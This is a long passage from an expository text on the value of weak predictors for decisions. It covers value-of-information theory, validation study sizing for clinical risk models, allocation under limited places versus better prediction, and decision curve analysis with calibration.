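When the outcome either occurs or does not, the full test requires checking only yes-or-no decisions, at every threshold. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World* (Börgers, 2023) proves that this is enough, because the value of any more complicated decision, including one with many possible actions, is a sum of the values of these simple ones. Blackwell (1953) had already shown in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that the comparison in this case depends only on the two kinds of error.

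The predictors can therefore be compared using their receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) points out that if one predictor's curve lies above the other's everywhere, any decision-maker would prefer it, whatever the losses from each error. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the threshold. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) reports that the ROC curves of calibrated forecasts cross exactly as often as the curves of their scores plotted against the decision threshold.

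*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) notes that Blackwell's ordering applies only to perfectly calibrated predictors and leaves many pairs unranked, so when a buyer asks a vendor for "the better model", there may not yet be an answer.

### When a little information is worth nothing

The first improvement over guessing can be worth less than later ones. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, a very small amount of information has zero marginal value. If information is worth anything at all under those conditions, its marginal value must increase over some range.

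In the running example, if the flag's sensitivity stays at 60%, the flag is pure noise when its false-positive rate *F* is also 60%, and it becomes more informative as *F* falls. At a threshold of 20%, the net benefit of following the flag is 0.06 − 0.225*F*, which is positive only if *F* is below 26.7%. Above that rate, the flagged group's risk is below 20% and the right choice is still to act on nobody.

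| False-positive rate | AUC | Risk of flagged cases | Value at a 20% threshold (per 1,000) | Value at a 10% threshold (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 0.575 | 12.9% | 0 | 15.0 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 18.2% | 0 | 30.0 |
| 26.7% | 0.67 | 20.0% | 0 | 33.3 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 25.0% | 15.0 | 40.0 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 40.0% | 37.5 | 50.0 |

Raising the AUC from 0.50 to 0.67 has no value for a user with a 20% threshold. Above 0.67, each percentage point cut from the false-positive rate is worth 2.25 true positives per 1,000. A user with a 10% threshold gains from the first improvement over 0.50, because the two defaults are equally good at that threshold and any evidence is enough to choose between them.

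Whitmeyer (2024) gives the general intuition in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. With a limited number of possible actions, each one is best over a range of beliefs. If a person's belief starts well inside one of those ranges, a signal that moves it only slightly cannot change the action. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, a working paper by Chade and Schlee, lists consequences that Radner and Stiglitz drew, including that nobody should buy information in small quantities and that demand for it should jump, rather than rise smoothly, when the price falls far enough.

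Radner and Stiglitz assumed that the probabilities of the different signals change smoothly as information increases from zero. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* concludes that the assumptions behind the result are fairly strong, and gives examples in which it fails without them. The original proof also allowed only a finite number of possible signals, which excludes most continuous scores. Chade and Schlee (2002), in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found conditions under which the result holds more generally.

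De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition on the signal alone under which the first small amount of information has zero marginal value for every user, whatever they want. If the condition fails, that information has positive marginal value for at least one set of payoffs. The flag in the table must fail the condition, since the user with a 10% threshold benefits from even the first small amount of information.

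Whitmeyer's own objection is about what "a little information" means. He measures the amount of information by how far a signal moves beliefs on average, and lets the user choose the most useful signal of a given size. The first small amount of information then always has a positive marginal value, as long as the choice of action is not trivial. If an adversary instead chooses the least useful signal of that size, this marginal value is almost always zero.

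For a user with a 20% threshold, the most useful small signal is one that rarely appears but is strong evidence when it does. For example, a flag with a sensitivity of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1% picks out 5 true cases and 9 others in 1,000 people. Its AUC is only 0.52, compared with 0.65 for the original flag. But the group it flags has a risk of 36%, so it is worth 2.75 true positives per 1,000 people to this user, while the original flag is worth nothing.

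However, developers of weak predictors can rarely choose the shape of their signal. The bell-curve score from the earlier comparison always gives somebody a risk above 20%, so its value is never exactly zero. But if the gap between its two groups shrank until the AUC was 0.56, the score would be worth less than one true positive per million people at that threshold, so Radner and Stiglitz are right about it in practice.

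### What it is worth to test the predictor

So far we have assumed that the flag's error rates are known. In practice they are estimates, often from a few hundred cases, so an organisation may adopt a predictor that it would reject if it knew the true rates. We can use the same reasoning to work out how much it is worth to learn more about them. Here the signal is a validation study, which tests a finished model on new cases, and the actions are to use the model, treat everyone or treat no one.

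The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from learning the true net benefit of each strategy before choosing:

EVPI = E[max(0, *NB*<sub>model</sub>, *NB*<sub>all</sub>)] − max(0, E[*NB*<sub>model</sub>], E[*NB*<sub>all</sub>]).

E is the average over the possible true values, and 0 is the net benefit of treating no one. As in Good's comparison, the formula subtracts the maximum of the averages from the average of the maxima.

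Suppose a hospital knows the flag's sensitivity is 60% and the base rate is 10%, but thinks the false-positive rate is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 patients of following the flag.

| Threshold | If the rate is 20% | If the rate is 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 20% | 15 | −30 | −7.5 |

At a threshold of 10%, the hospital should use the flag in either case, so the EVPI is zero and a study would have no value. At 20%, the hospital should not use the flag on present evidence. But there is a 50% chance that it is missing a gain of 15 per 1,000 patients, so the EVPI is 7.5 per 1,000.

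No real study gives perfect information. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from a study of a given size:

EVSI = E<sub>data</sub>[max over strategies of E(*NB* | data)] − max over strategies of E(*NB*).

Suppose a pilot study would indicate the correct false-positive rate 80% of the time. After a favourable result, the flag's expected net benefit at the 20% threshold is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 30 = 6 per 1,000. The hospital would get such a result half the time, so the pilot is worth 3 per 1,000. If the pilot were right only two-thirds of the time, the expected net benefit after a favourable result would be zero, so the pilot, like some weak predictors, would be too inaccurate to improve the decision.

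### Case studies with heart attack data

Mohsen Sadatsafavi and co-authors have developed these calculations for medical risk models, mostly with data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. The models predict death within 30 days, and more aggressive treatment is justified when that risk is above 2%. These models are stronger than the weak predictors considered here, but it is uncertain whether using them is better than treating everyone, because the 2% threshold is far below the base rate of about 7%.

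Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, tested one such model, with an AUC of 0.85, on 500 patients. Its net benefit was 0.0692, against 0.0672 for treating everyone. They then redrew the sample at random 10,000 times to see how the result might have varied. The model came out best in 75.9% of the draws and treating everyone in the other 24.1%. The average gain missed by always using the model, which is the EVPI, was 0.0005. With about 800,000 heart attacks a year in the United States, that is equivalent to 400 true positives or 19,600 needless treatments a year. (The treatment might not save a patient whom the model correctly flags.)

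A later paper on the same data, *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024), shows how thin the evidence was. Of the 500 patients, 149 had predicted risks below 2%, and 2 of those 149 died. That death rate, 1.3%, was low enough to withhold the aggressive treatment, but one more death would have raised it to 2.0% and eliminated the model's advantage.

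This paper put the EVPI at 0.00125, two and a half times the earlier figure. It began from a neutral assumption about the model's error rates, which works roughly like adding a few imaginary patients, including one missed death. Because there were so few deaths below the threshold, this was enough to bring the model almost level with treating everyone. An organisation that reports an EVPI should therefore state its starting assumptions.

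A further study of 1,000 patients would be worth 0.00101, about four-fifths of the maximum, and enlarging it beyond 4,000 patients would add little. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, the EVPI was zero even with only the original 500 patients, because the model was clearly better than either default.

Making the right decision may take less data than measuring accuracy precisely. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) planned a hypothetical London test of a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19. They would need 306 patients to be 90% sure of identifying the best strategy at a 20% threshold, but 1,181 to be 90% sure of estimating one measure of calibration as precisely as they wanted. They settled on 522, because more than doubling that number would have raised the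 expected gain in net benefit by only 8.8%.

### Adopt, reject or test further

The standard advice in decision theory is to decide separately which strategy to use and whether to run a study. The organisation should use the strategy with the highest expected net benefit now, and should run a study if the EVSI multiplied by the number of future decisions exceeds the study's cost in the same units. In the hypothetical hospital, a user with a 10% threshold should adopt the flag and skip the study. A user with a 20% threshold should leave the flag off and consider the pilot, which would be worth 30 true positives over 10,000 patients. If the EVPI multiplied by the number of future decisions is less than the cost of any useful study, the organisation should drop a flag with a negative expected net benefit.

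Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, explain that this separation works only if the organisation is neutral about risk and can reverse its choice without losing money. Neither is likely in a hospital that has to retrain staff and rebuild its records system. Their model, built from 1,000 patients, had an expected net benefit only 0.0006 higher than treating everyone, with a 27% risk that using it was the wrong decision. Knowing the correct risks for the same inputs would have added another 0.0005. They suggest that developers should consider collecting more data before moving on when better information could add about as much benefit as the model does. That seems sensible, since the hospital would lose little by waiting.

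More data can be used to test a model or to rebuild it. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026) separate the two by asking how much uncertainty would remain if the validation sample were unlimited. They built a heart attack model on 1,231 patients and tested it on 1,717. At a 2% threshold, its advantage over the better default was 0.0010 (95% interval −0.0013 to 0.0033), and 58% of the variance came from the model's development. A larger validation study alone would therefore leave most of that uncertainty, and the next version of the model might perform quite differently. At a 10% threshold, the advantage was 0.0152, the interval was entirely above zero, and development accounted for only 26% of the variance. They think decision-makers who care mainly about net benefit at 10% might reasonably adopt the model, while those who want to tell patients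 their individual risks might wait.

These calculations cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of cases. If next year's patients differ from those in the sample, or another hospital records blood pressure differently, the EVPI can be close to zero even though the model will fail on the new data.

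## Choosing whom to serve when places are limited

The calculations so far have assumed that an organisation can act on as many cases as it likes. But a tutoring scheme with 1,000 pupils and only 100 places must choose 100 pupils to fill them. Without a predictor, it would probably hold a lottery or take whoever applied first, which is equivalent to a lottery if the order of application is unrelated to need.

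Suppose the outcome in the running example is leaving school early, and that 100 of the 1,000 pupils will leave and 330 are flagged. A lottery for 100 places among all the pupils gives places to 10 future leavers on average, while a lottery among only the flagged pupils gives places to 18. The second lottery therefore misses fewer future leavers and gives fewer places to pupils who would have stayed anyway (82 instead of 90). Because using the flag reduces both errors, the people running the scheme don't need to decide how much worse one is than the other.

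Whether to fill the places still depends on the threshold probability. If tutoring is worthwhile only for pupils whose risk is above 20%, the net benefit of filling the 100 places is −12.5 true positives with the first lottery and −2.3 with the second, so leaving them empty would be better than either. The case for using a weak predictor here therefore depends on already having established that filling the places does more good than leaving them empty.

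### What selection adds to a lottery

Personnel psychologists worked out the value of choosing people by a score when they wanted to know whether employment tests paid for themselves. Their formula, usually credited to Hubert Brogden, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, is

gain per person selected = *r* × *SD* × mean standard score of those selected.

Here *r* is the correlation between the score and the value of selecting someone, and *SD* is the standard deviation of that value, which measures how much it varies between people. A standard score is how many standard deviations someone's score is above the average. The formula assumes that value rises linearly with the score.

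Suppose a job-training scheme has room for a tenth of its applicants, and the benefit of a place varies between them with a standard deviation of £10,000. The scheme picks the applicants who score highest on a predictor that has a correlation of 0.2 with the benefit, and so explains only 4% of its variance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chosen tenth score an average of 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Compared with a lottery, the predictor adds an average of 0.2 × £10,000 × 1.755 = £3,510 per place. A perfect predictor would add £17,550.

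| Share of applicants served | Mean standard score | Gain per place | Gain per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.665 | £5,330 | £53,300 |
| 10% | 1.755 | £3,510 | £351,000 |
| 50% | 0.798 | £1,596 | £798,000 |
| 90% | 0.195 | £390 | £351,000 |

These gains do not account for costs, which can matter a great deal when places are scarce. If scoring an applicant costs £50, a scheme that serves one in ten applicants spends £500 on scoring for each place. A scheme that serves one in a hundred spends £5,000, which is almost the whole gain.

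The formula also works for the flag if we treat it as a score. The flag's correlation with leaving school is 0.191, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no outcome is 0.3, and flagged pupils score 1.425 standard deviations above the average. Multiplying the three gives 0.082, or about 8 more future leavers per 100 places, as before.

With a fixed threshold of 20%, improving the flag from guesswork to its actual AUC of 0.65 added no value. When the number of places is fixed instead, any improvement adds value because the gain is proportional to *r*. Even a correlation of 0.02 adds £351 per place in the training scheme. In a lottery, swapping one applicant for another carries no expected loss, so the slightest evidence justifies the swap. The same applies to a user whose threshold equals the base rate.

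The predictor has to correlate positively with how much people would benefit from a place, which may differ from their risk of the outcome. If the people at highest risk gain least from training, choosing them could be worse than choosing by lottery.

### More places or better predictions

A scheme with money to spare can improve its predictor or open more places. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two. In the main model, the benefit of a place follows a bell curve with mean *µ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the scheme serves the share *α* of people with the highest predicted benefit. The average gain per member of the population is

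*αµ* + *rσφ*(*z*),

where *z* is the cut-off in standard deviations and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The first term is what a lottery would achieve. The second is the psychologists' gain per place multiplied by the share of people served.

Perdomo then defines the prediction-access ratio as the gain from slightly more places divided by the gain from slightly better prediction. When places are scarce, the ratio is roughly *r*/*α*, and a higher average benefit raises it further.

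Suppose the training scheme has 200 places for 10,000 people, the average benefit is £2,000, and the standard deviation and predictor are the same as before. Opening 100 more places would add about £592,000 in benefits. Raising the correlation from 0.20 to 0.21 would add about £48,000. The new places are better value unless they cost more than about 12 times as much as improving the predictor.

This is consistent with the table, where the gain per place is largest when places are scarcest. A better predictor can only improve the choice of who gets the few existing places, while a new place gives one more person the full benefit.

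On this view, a predictor is good enough when the next pound would do more good if spent on something other than improving it. Leaving aside the average benefit, Perdomo's rule is that the correlation *r* should be at least the share of people served multiplied by the ratio of the cost of extra access to the cost of better prediction. If a programme serves 2% of people, a correlation of 0.2 is roughly good enough when one more percentage point of access costs no more than ten times as much as raising the correlation by 0.01.

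The scheme hardly needs a predictor when people would benefit by similar amounts. If the average benefit were £10,000 and the standard deviation £1,000, serving the tenth of people ranked highest by a perfect predictor would raise the average benefit among those served to £11,755. A predictor with a correlation of 0.2 would raise it to £10,351, and a lottery might be preferable because it is simpler.

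Perdomo also considers benefits that either occur or do not, such as finding a job. The case for adding places is stronger for these benefits. The scheme should usually expand until it has about as many places as there are people who would benefit, and only then focus on improving the predictor.

These results assume that the people running the scheme know its costs and can predict the benefit of a place directly, and that a place helps most people. Perdomo excludes invasive medical examinations, for example, because a predictor is also useful for sparing people harm from them. The other models in this section also leave out such harm, since they assume that a place given to the wrong person is at worst wasted.

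### Finding the people in greatest need

Public services often try to reach the people in greatest need, whether or not those people would benefit most. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study an office that wants to find the worst-off share *β* of a population but can screen only a share *α*. They measure success by *V*, the fraction of the worst-off whom the office screens. Their ratio is

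[*V*(*α* + Δ, *R*²) − *V*(*α*, *R*²)] / [*V*(*α*, *R*² + Δ) − *V*(*α*, *R*²)],

where *R*² is the share of variance that the predictor explains and Δ is a small improvement. The office should expand screening if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of the better predictor, is less than this ratio.

In a bell-curve model, the ratio for small improvements is provably at least 1 whenever *R*² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the office can screen no more people than the group contains. If *R*² is between 0.2 and 0.5 and the target group is at least 15% of the population, the ratio is at least 1 for any capacity up to half the population. The ratio becomes very large as capacity approaches zero.

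Prediction has been called "a first and last-mile effort" because improving it matters most at two extremes. The last mile is when the predictor is nearly perfect and capacity exactly matches the size of the target group. The first mile is when *R*² is near zero, though this result depends on measuring improvement in *R*² rather than in correlation. Raising *R*² from 0 to 1% raises the correlation from 0 to 0.10, while raising it from 25% to 26% raises the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.51. Since the gain from selection is proportional to the correlation, the first percentage point of variance explained is worth about ten times as much as the twenty-sixth. If a very weak predictor costs little to build, it therefore captures the least expensive part of the gain.

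Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then tested these ideas on German employment records covering 274,515 jobseekers. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. The model explained 15% of the variance in how long people stayed unemployed. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

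Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells found 28% of the long-term unemployed, nearly three times as many as random selection would. Screening 25% found 56%. To find three-quarters of the long-term unemployed, the office would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers, even though only 15% were long-term unemployed. For this model, screening an extra ten percentage points of jobseekers generally found more of the long-term unemployed than raising *R*² by ten points would have, until the office could already screen a large share of jobseekers.

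The researchers also tried a four-level decision tree, which fits on a sheet of paper. It found 1% to 8% fewer of the people in greatest need than the full model did, depending on capacity. An employment office could make up the difference by screening slightly more people, so the full model is worth having only if it costs less than those extra screenings.

The case study supports the theory even though the theory's bell-curve assumptions are false there, but its better predictor is hypothetical. The researchers simulated it by shrinking all of the model's errors in the same proportion, and a real office might find no data that would do this, however much it spent. They also counted how many people were found, not how many were helped back into work.

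### Choosing people or choosing schools

A scheme can also choose whole units, such as schools or neighbourhoods, and serve most of the people in them. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites evidence that early warning systems in Wisconsin schools can deliver much of their value without predicting each pupil's risk.

*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares the two approaches mathematically. A planner can pay for a predictor and serve the worst-off individuals, or use freely available averages to find the worst-off units. In the paper's basic model, everyone below a certain level of welfare gains the same amount from help, and people above it gain less.

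Suppose that 40% of pupils across many equal-sized schools don't need tutoring, and that this share ranges evenly from 8% in the neediest school to 72% in the least needy. The budget covers tutoring for a quarter of all pupils. Tutoring everyone in the neediest quarter of schools would give 16% of the places to pupils who don't need them. A perfect predictor would avoid this waste, but if it costs more than 16% of the budget, fewer pupils who need tutoring will get it.

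If the schools were more alike, with shares ranging from 32% to 48%, serving the neediest quarter of them would waste 34% of the places. If the schools were as unequal as before but the budget covered three-quarters of pupils, the waste would be 32%. In either case, the planner could afford to spend about twice as much on the predictor. Choosing individuals therefore works best when inequality between units is low and the budget is large.

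A pupil's school is itself a predictor of need. Among the unequal schools, it explains about 14% of the variance in who needs tutoring, which is respectable for a weak predictor. Among the more equal schools, it explains less than 1%. The choice is therefore between a weak predictor that is free and a better one that leaves fewer places for tutoring.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the result with household incomes in American school districts, assuming that prediction costs 20% of the budget and that the budget covers half of the districts. Choosing districts does better than choosing individuals in greater Los Angeles and New York State, but worse in Utah. Inequality between the New York districts is almost twice that in Los Angeles and four times that in Utah. Predictions from records that a district already holds might cost much less than the assumed 20%.

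The paper's title also overstates its theorems. Its conditions for individual selection are conditions for winning in every population with a given average and level of inequality, so a predictor that fails them may still be the better choice in the planner's actual population.

Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, object to a different part of the model. Shirali and colleagues let school staff steer help away from the best-off pupils at no cost, but the central planner must pay for predictions. Jacobsen and Kohli call this an asymmetry because the staff are also choosing individuals. Their own version of the model serves everyone in a chosen unit.

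They first suppose that the planner must pay to measure people's welfare directly. The result depends on how much it costs to measure one person compared with helping one. Suppose there are places for 10% of people, 40% of the population don't need help, and the Gini coefficient of that share across units is 0.25 (0 would mean all units are alike). In large populations, by their bounds, choosing individuals is better only if measuring a person costs less than about 4% of what it costs to help one. If measuring costs more than 90% as much as helping, choosing individuals is no better than a lottery, but choosing units still is better than a lottery.

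When the planner predicts welfare from other data instead, the difficulty of predicting individuals becomes important. Averaging over a school cancels much of the unpredictable variation between its pupils, so weak individual predictions affect the choice of units such as schools less than the choice of individuals. These comparisons use worst-case bounds, and either method could perform better than its bound suggests in a particular population.

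Jacobsen and Kohli mainly wanted to add privacy. Receiving an anti-poverty payment can reveal that someone is poor, so they require differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much others can learn from one person's data. They expected this requirement to affect the choice between individuals and units, but it made little difference, because protecting privacy causes negligible loss in large populations under both approaches.

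The unit approach works less well when outcomes are rare. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025), a study of eviction, argues that outreach without individual targeting can be wasteful when few households face an eviction filing. It also examines how unequal the units must be before one method outperforms the other, a threshold that a general theorem about "high" and "low" inequality does not specify.

A planner can choose well between units without precise estimates of how much each would benefit. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Hardt and Casacuberta, 2026) considers a planner who estimates these benefits for *M* units from sample data. Estimating every benefit to within an error of *ε* requires on the order of *M*/*ε*² observations. Getting within a fraction *ε* of the best possible total benefit requires only about *M*/*ε*, if the benefits are spread smoothly around the cut-off. For *ε* =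 0.01, ignoring constants, the planner needs 100 observations per unit instead of 10,000.

Most errors in the estimates don't change who is served, which keeps the loss small. If the estimates are off by about 0.1, they misplace only units whose true benefit is within about 0.1 of the cut-off. Those units make up about 0.1 of the total, and swapping one for another loses only about 0.1 because their benefits are nearly equal. The total loss is therefore about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

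### Acting now or waiting to learn more

A planner may be able to improve a weak predictor by waiting, but some people will suffer the outcome in the meantime. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tenants have a 30% chance of eviction each month and the other 900 have a 2% chance. After three months, about 66 of the 100 high-risk tenants and 53 of the other 900 have lost their homes. The planner now knows more about each remaining tenant, but the high-risk tenants, who most need help, make up only 4% of those who remain, down from 10%.

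*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) studies a general version of this problem. In its model, each person has a fixed chance of failing in each period, and people with a higher chance show warning signs, such as missed payments, more often. The planner helps the people with the most warning signs. Estimates of individual risk improve over time, but the ranking of the people who remain can get worse, because those who were easiest to identify fail first.

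When help is fully effective and the planner must give it all out at once, they derive a date after which waiting longer cannot increase the total benefit. In long programmes this date is close to the halfway point, and it comes earlier when risks are more unequal or the budget is larger. In short programmes the date is too late to be useful. With places for 10% of people, it falls after the programme ends unless the programme lasts at least 17 periods. Their simulations, some of which use American data on school dropout, show the same effects of budget and inequality in shorter programmes.

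With a small budget, it is thus better to wait for better information in this model, whereas in Perdomo's it is better to spend on places than on prediction. The two results are compatible because waiting takes time rather than money, so a planner who acts early has no savings to spend on more places. When there are only a few places, it is worth taking longer to find the right people, as long as enough of them are still there to help.

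This analysis assumes that the distribution of risk in the population is known. AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) asked in *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* whether a planner could learn enough about that distribution from the warnings and failures. The distribution's moments are the averages of the risk, its square, its cube and so on, which together describe the distribution's shape. In the standard version of the model, the first period reveals one moment and each later period reveals two more.

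The planner can use these moments to calculate what share of the remaining people will fail in the next period. They may not determine the best date to act, because two populations with different best dates can produce identical observations. Observing more people for the same length of time doesn't resolve this.

AlHamidi and colleagues checked 30 simulated settings, with exact calculations in place of samples.

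| Periods observed | Best date determined | Best remaining date determined | Of these, act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 14 |
| 4 | 27 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 27 |

Longer observation usually settled the question, but in most cases where it identified the best date overall, that date had already passed. The planner could use the answer only for a later group of people with similar risks.

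The unavoidable loss from this ambiguity was often small. Among the constructed pairs of indistinguishable populations with different best dates after two periods, the median unavoidable loss was 1.4% of the achievable benefit and the largest was 6.3%. These are lower limits, so actual losses could be greater.

Always acting in the first period is also risky. In simulations with 1,000 people, it achieved less than 85.4% of the best possible benefit in the worst tenth of runs. Fitting the risk distribution as closely as possible to two periods of data and then choosing a date raised that threshold only to 86.7%. Stopping the fitting procedure after 55 steps raised it to 99.6%, despite a worse fit to the data. Stopping early tended to overestimate one of the moments, which happened to discourage acting too soon in these settings. In other populations that would produce the same observations,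 stopping early can do worse than fitting as closely as possible.

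## Decision curves: measuring benefit on past cases

Most examples so far have assumed the error rates. For a real predictor, they have to be estimated from past cases, and its potential users will disagree about the threshold probability. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin addressed both problems in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), which introduced the decision curve to medicine. Their method needs only the predicted risks and outcomes of the cases used to test the predictor, whereas earlier decision analyses often required separate data on costs and preferences. By 2023, nearly 2,000 medical papers a year mentioned the method in their abstracts.

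### Drawing and reading the curve

The analyst first chooses a range of risk thresholds at which reasonable people might take a particular action. Vickers and colleagues imagine a urologist who chooses 5% to 20% for prostate biopsies. The urologist would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which means a threshold of 10%, and knows colleagues who might act at 6% or 7%. The urologist thinks nobody should act below 5%, because about 5% of all 70-year-olds have high-grade cancer and about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Some older patients might agree to a biopsy only if their risk was at least 15%, but few would refuse one if it was above 20%.

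For each threshold in the range, the analyst counts the true and false positives that would result from acting on every case at or above it, and calculates the net benefit. Acting on everyone gives a second line on the plot, and acting on no one gives a flat line at zero. At any threshold, the best strategy is the one with the highest line.

In their step-by-step guide, Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for men with raised prostate-specific antigen (PSA), 10% of whom have high-grade cancer. The test has a sensitivity of 40% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so its AUC is 0.65, the same as the flag's in the running example. Its decision curve passes through these points.

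| Threshold | Net benefit of biopsy for every man | Net benefit of biopsy after a positive test | Net biopsies avoided per 100 men, compared with biopsy for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.035 | −33 |
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.030 | 27 |
| 15% | −0.059 | 0.024 | 47 |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0.018 | 57 |

The last column is the difference in net benefit multiplied by (1 − *t*)/*t*, and is easier to understand when every man currently has a biopsy. Out of 100 men, the test spares 81 without high-grade cancer a biopsy and misses 6 who have it. At a threshold of 10%, each missed cancer counts as much as 9 needless biopsies, so the net reduction in needless biopsies is 81 − (6 × 9) = 27. At 5%, each missed cancer counts as much as 19 needless biopsies, and the test does more harm than good.

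If no man currently has a biopsy, the relevant comparison is with a net benefit of zero, and at a threshold of 10% the test gains the equivalent of 3 true positives per 100 men. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, recommend reading the plot vertically, comparing strategies at one threshold rather than one strategy's height at different thresholds.

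They also suggest dividing net benefit by the base rate, so that a perfect predictor scores 100%. This makes the size of a result easier to judge, but it can make a predictor look more useful than it is when a default strategy already does well. In one of their examples, a biomarker scores 55% at a threshold of 6%, but treating everyone scores 43%.

### What the curves show about particular models

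Two published calculators, Sunnybrook and PCPT, estimate a man's risk of prostate cancer before a biopsy. When researchers compared them in men with raised PSA, Sunnybrook had the higher AUC (0.67 versus 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't decide from these figures which calculator to use, or whether to use either. The decision curve showed that neither calculator did better than biopsying every man unless the threshold was above about 30%, and few men would need a 30% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. For aggressive cancer alone, the AUCs were higher, at 0.72 and 0.67, but the calculators still helped only at thresholds well above 10%.

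A miscalibrated model can still be useful if it ranks patients well. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate model with an AUC of 0.82 that underestimates risk by about a third, so about 15% of the men it puts at 10% risk have high-grade cancer. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is still 0.014 higher than that of biopsying everyone, which is equivalent to avoiding about 13 biopsies per 100 men. At 5% the gain is only 0.002, and at very low thresholds the model does slightly worse than biopsying everyone.

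A model may also suit one action but not another. One model predicted elderly patients' risk of dying within six months, and it had a higher net benefit than either default at thresholds from 5% to 25%. Its evaluators thought it could help doctors decide which patients to ask about their wishes for future care, because that conversation is worthwhile even when the risk is fairly low. They advised against using it to refer patients to a hospice, which generally requires a risk above 25%.

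When a model needs an extra measurement, the curve can show how many people would have to undergo it for each needless action avoided. *Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* (2022) gives the example of adding cholesterol to a model that uses age and sex to decide which patients with chest pain should have cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart. At a threshold of 15%, adding cholesterol raises net benefit by only 0.0005, so more than 300 patients would need the test to avoid one catheterisation. That is probably worthwhile for a cheap blood test whose result is often already on file, but it would be hard to justify for a magnetic resonance scan. At a threshold of 30%, adding cholesterol avoids about 4 catheterisations per 100 patients, or one for every 25 tests, so a more burdensome test might be acceptable.

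### When the probabilities are wrong

Miscalibration matters because it puts people on the wrong side of the threshold. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, makes this visible by rewriting net benefit as

NB = [*s*/(1 − *t*)] × (observed risk of flagged cases − *t*),

where *s* is the share of cases that the model flags at threshold *t*. The model beats both defaults only if, as before, the threshold lies between the observed risks of the unflagged and the flagged cases.

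The bell-curve score from the earlier example has an AUC of 0.65 and is used in a hospital where 10% of patients have the outcome. It would overestimate risk there if its developers had calibrated it in a population with a 20% base rate, and underestimate risk if they had calibrated it in one with a 5% base rate.

| | Score overestimates, threshold 20% | Score underestimates, threshold 5% |
|---|---|---|
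| Observed risk of flagged patients | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Observed risk of unflagged patients | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gain over the better default, per 1,000 patients | −27.6 | −10.5 |
| Gain after recalibration, per 1,000 patients | 2.4 | 1.4 |

In the first case, the hospital treats people whose risk is too low, and would do better to treat no one. In the second, it leaves people untreated whose risk is high enough, and would do better to treat everyone. Overestimation typically causes harm at thresholds above the base rate, and underestimation at thresholds below it. A miscalibrated score can therefore do worse than treating no one at some thresholds and worse than treating everyone at others. It cannot do worse than both at the same threshold unless the people it flags have a lower risk, on average, than the people it does not flag.

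Recalibration fixes both cases without improving the ranking. To correct the overestimate, the hospital multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 4/9, the ratio of the odds at a 10% base rate to the odds at 20%. Hoessly points out that this is usually much easier than improving discrimination, which tends to require better inputs or a new model. But recalibration could not make this score very useful, since it turned a loss of 27.6 true positives per 1,000 patients into a gain of only 2.4.

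Weak predictors are especially vulnerable to this problem. Their correct probabilities lie close together, so a modest shift can move many people across the threshold, and their benefit is small to begin with. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* likewise finds that net benefit is most sensitive to errors in risks near the treatment threshold.

The way developers train a model can cause miscalibration. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts dangerous bulges in the coronary arteries of children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The developers had artificially raised the share of these rare cases in the training data, so the model predicted about 20 times as many cases as occurred. A single correction to all the predictions made the two numbers match, although the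 95% interval for their ratio still ran from 0.5 to 2. The recalibrated model had a higher net benefit than either default at thresholds from 1% to 28%.

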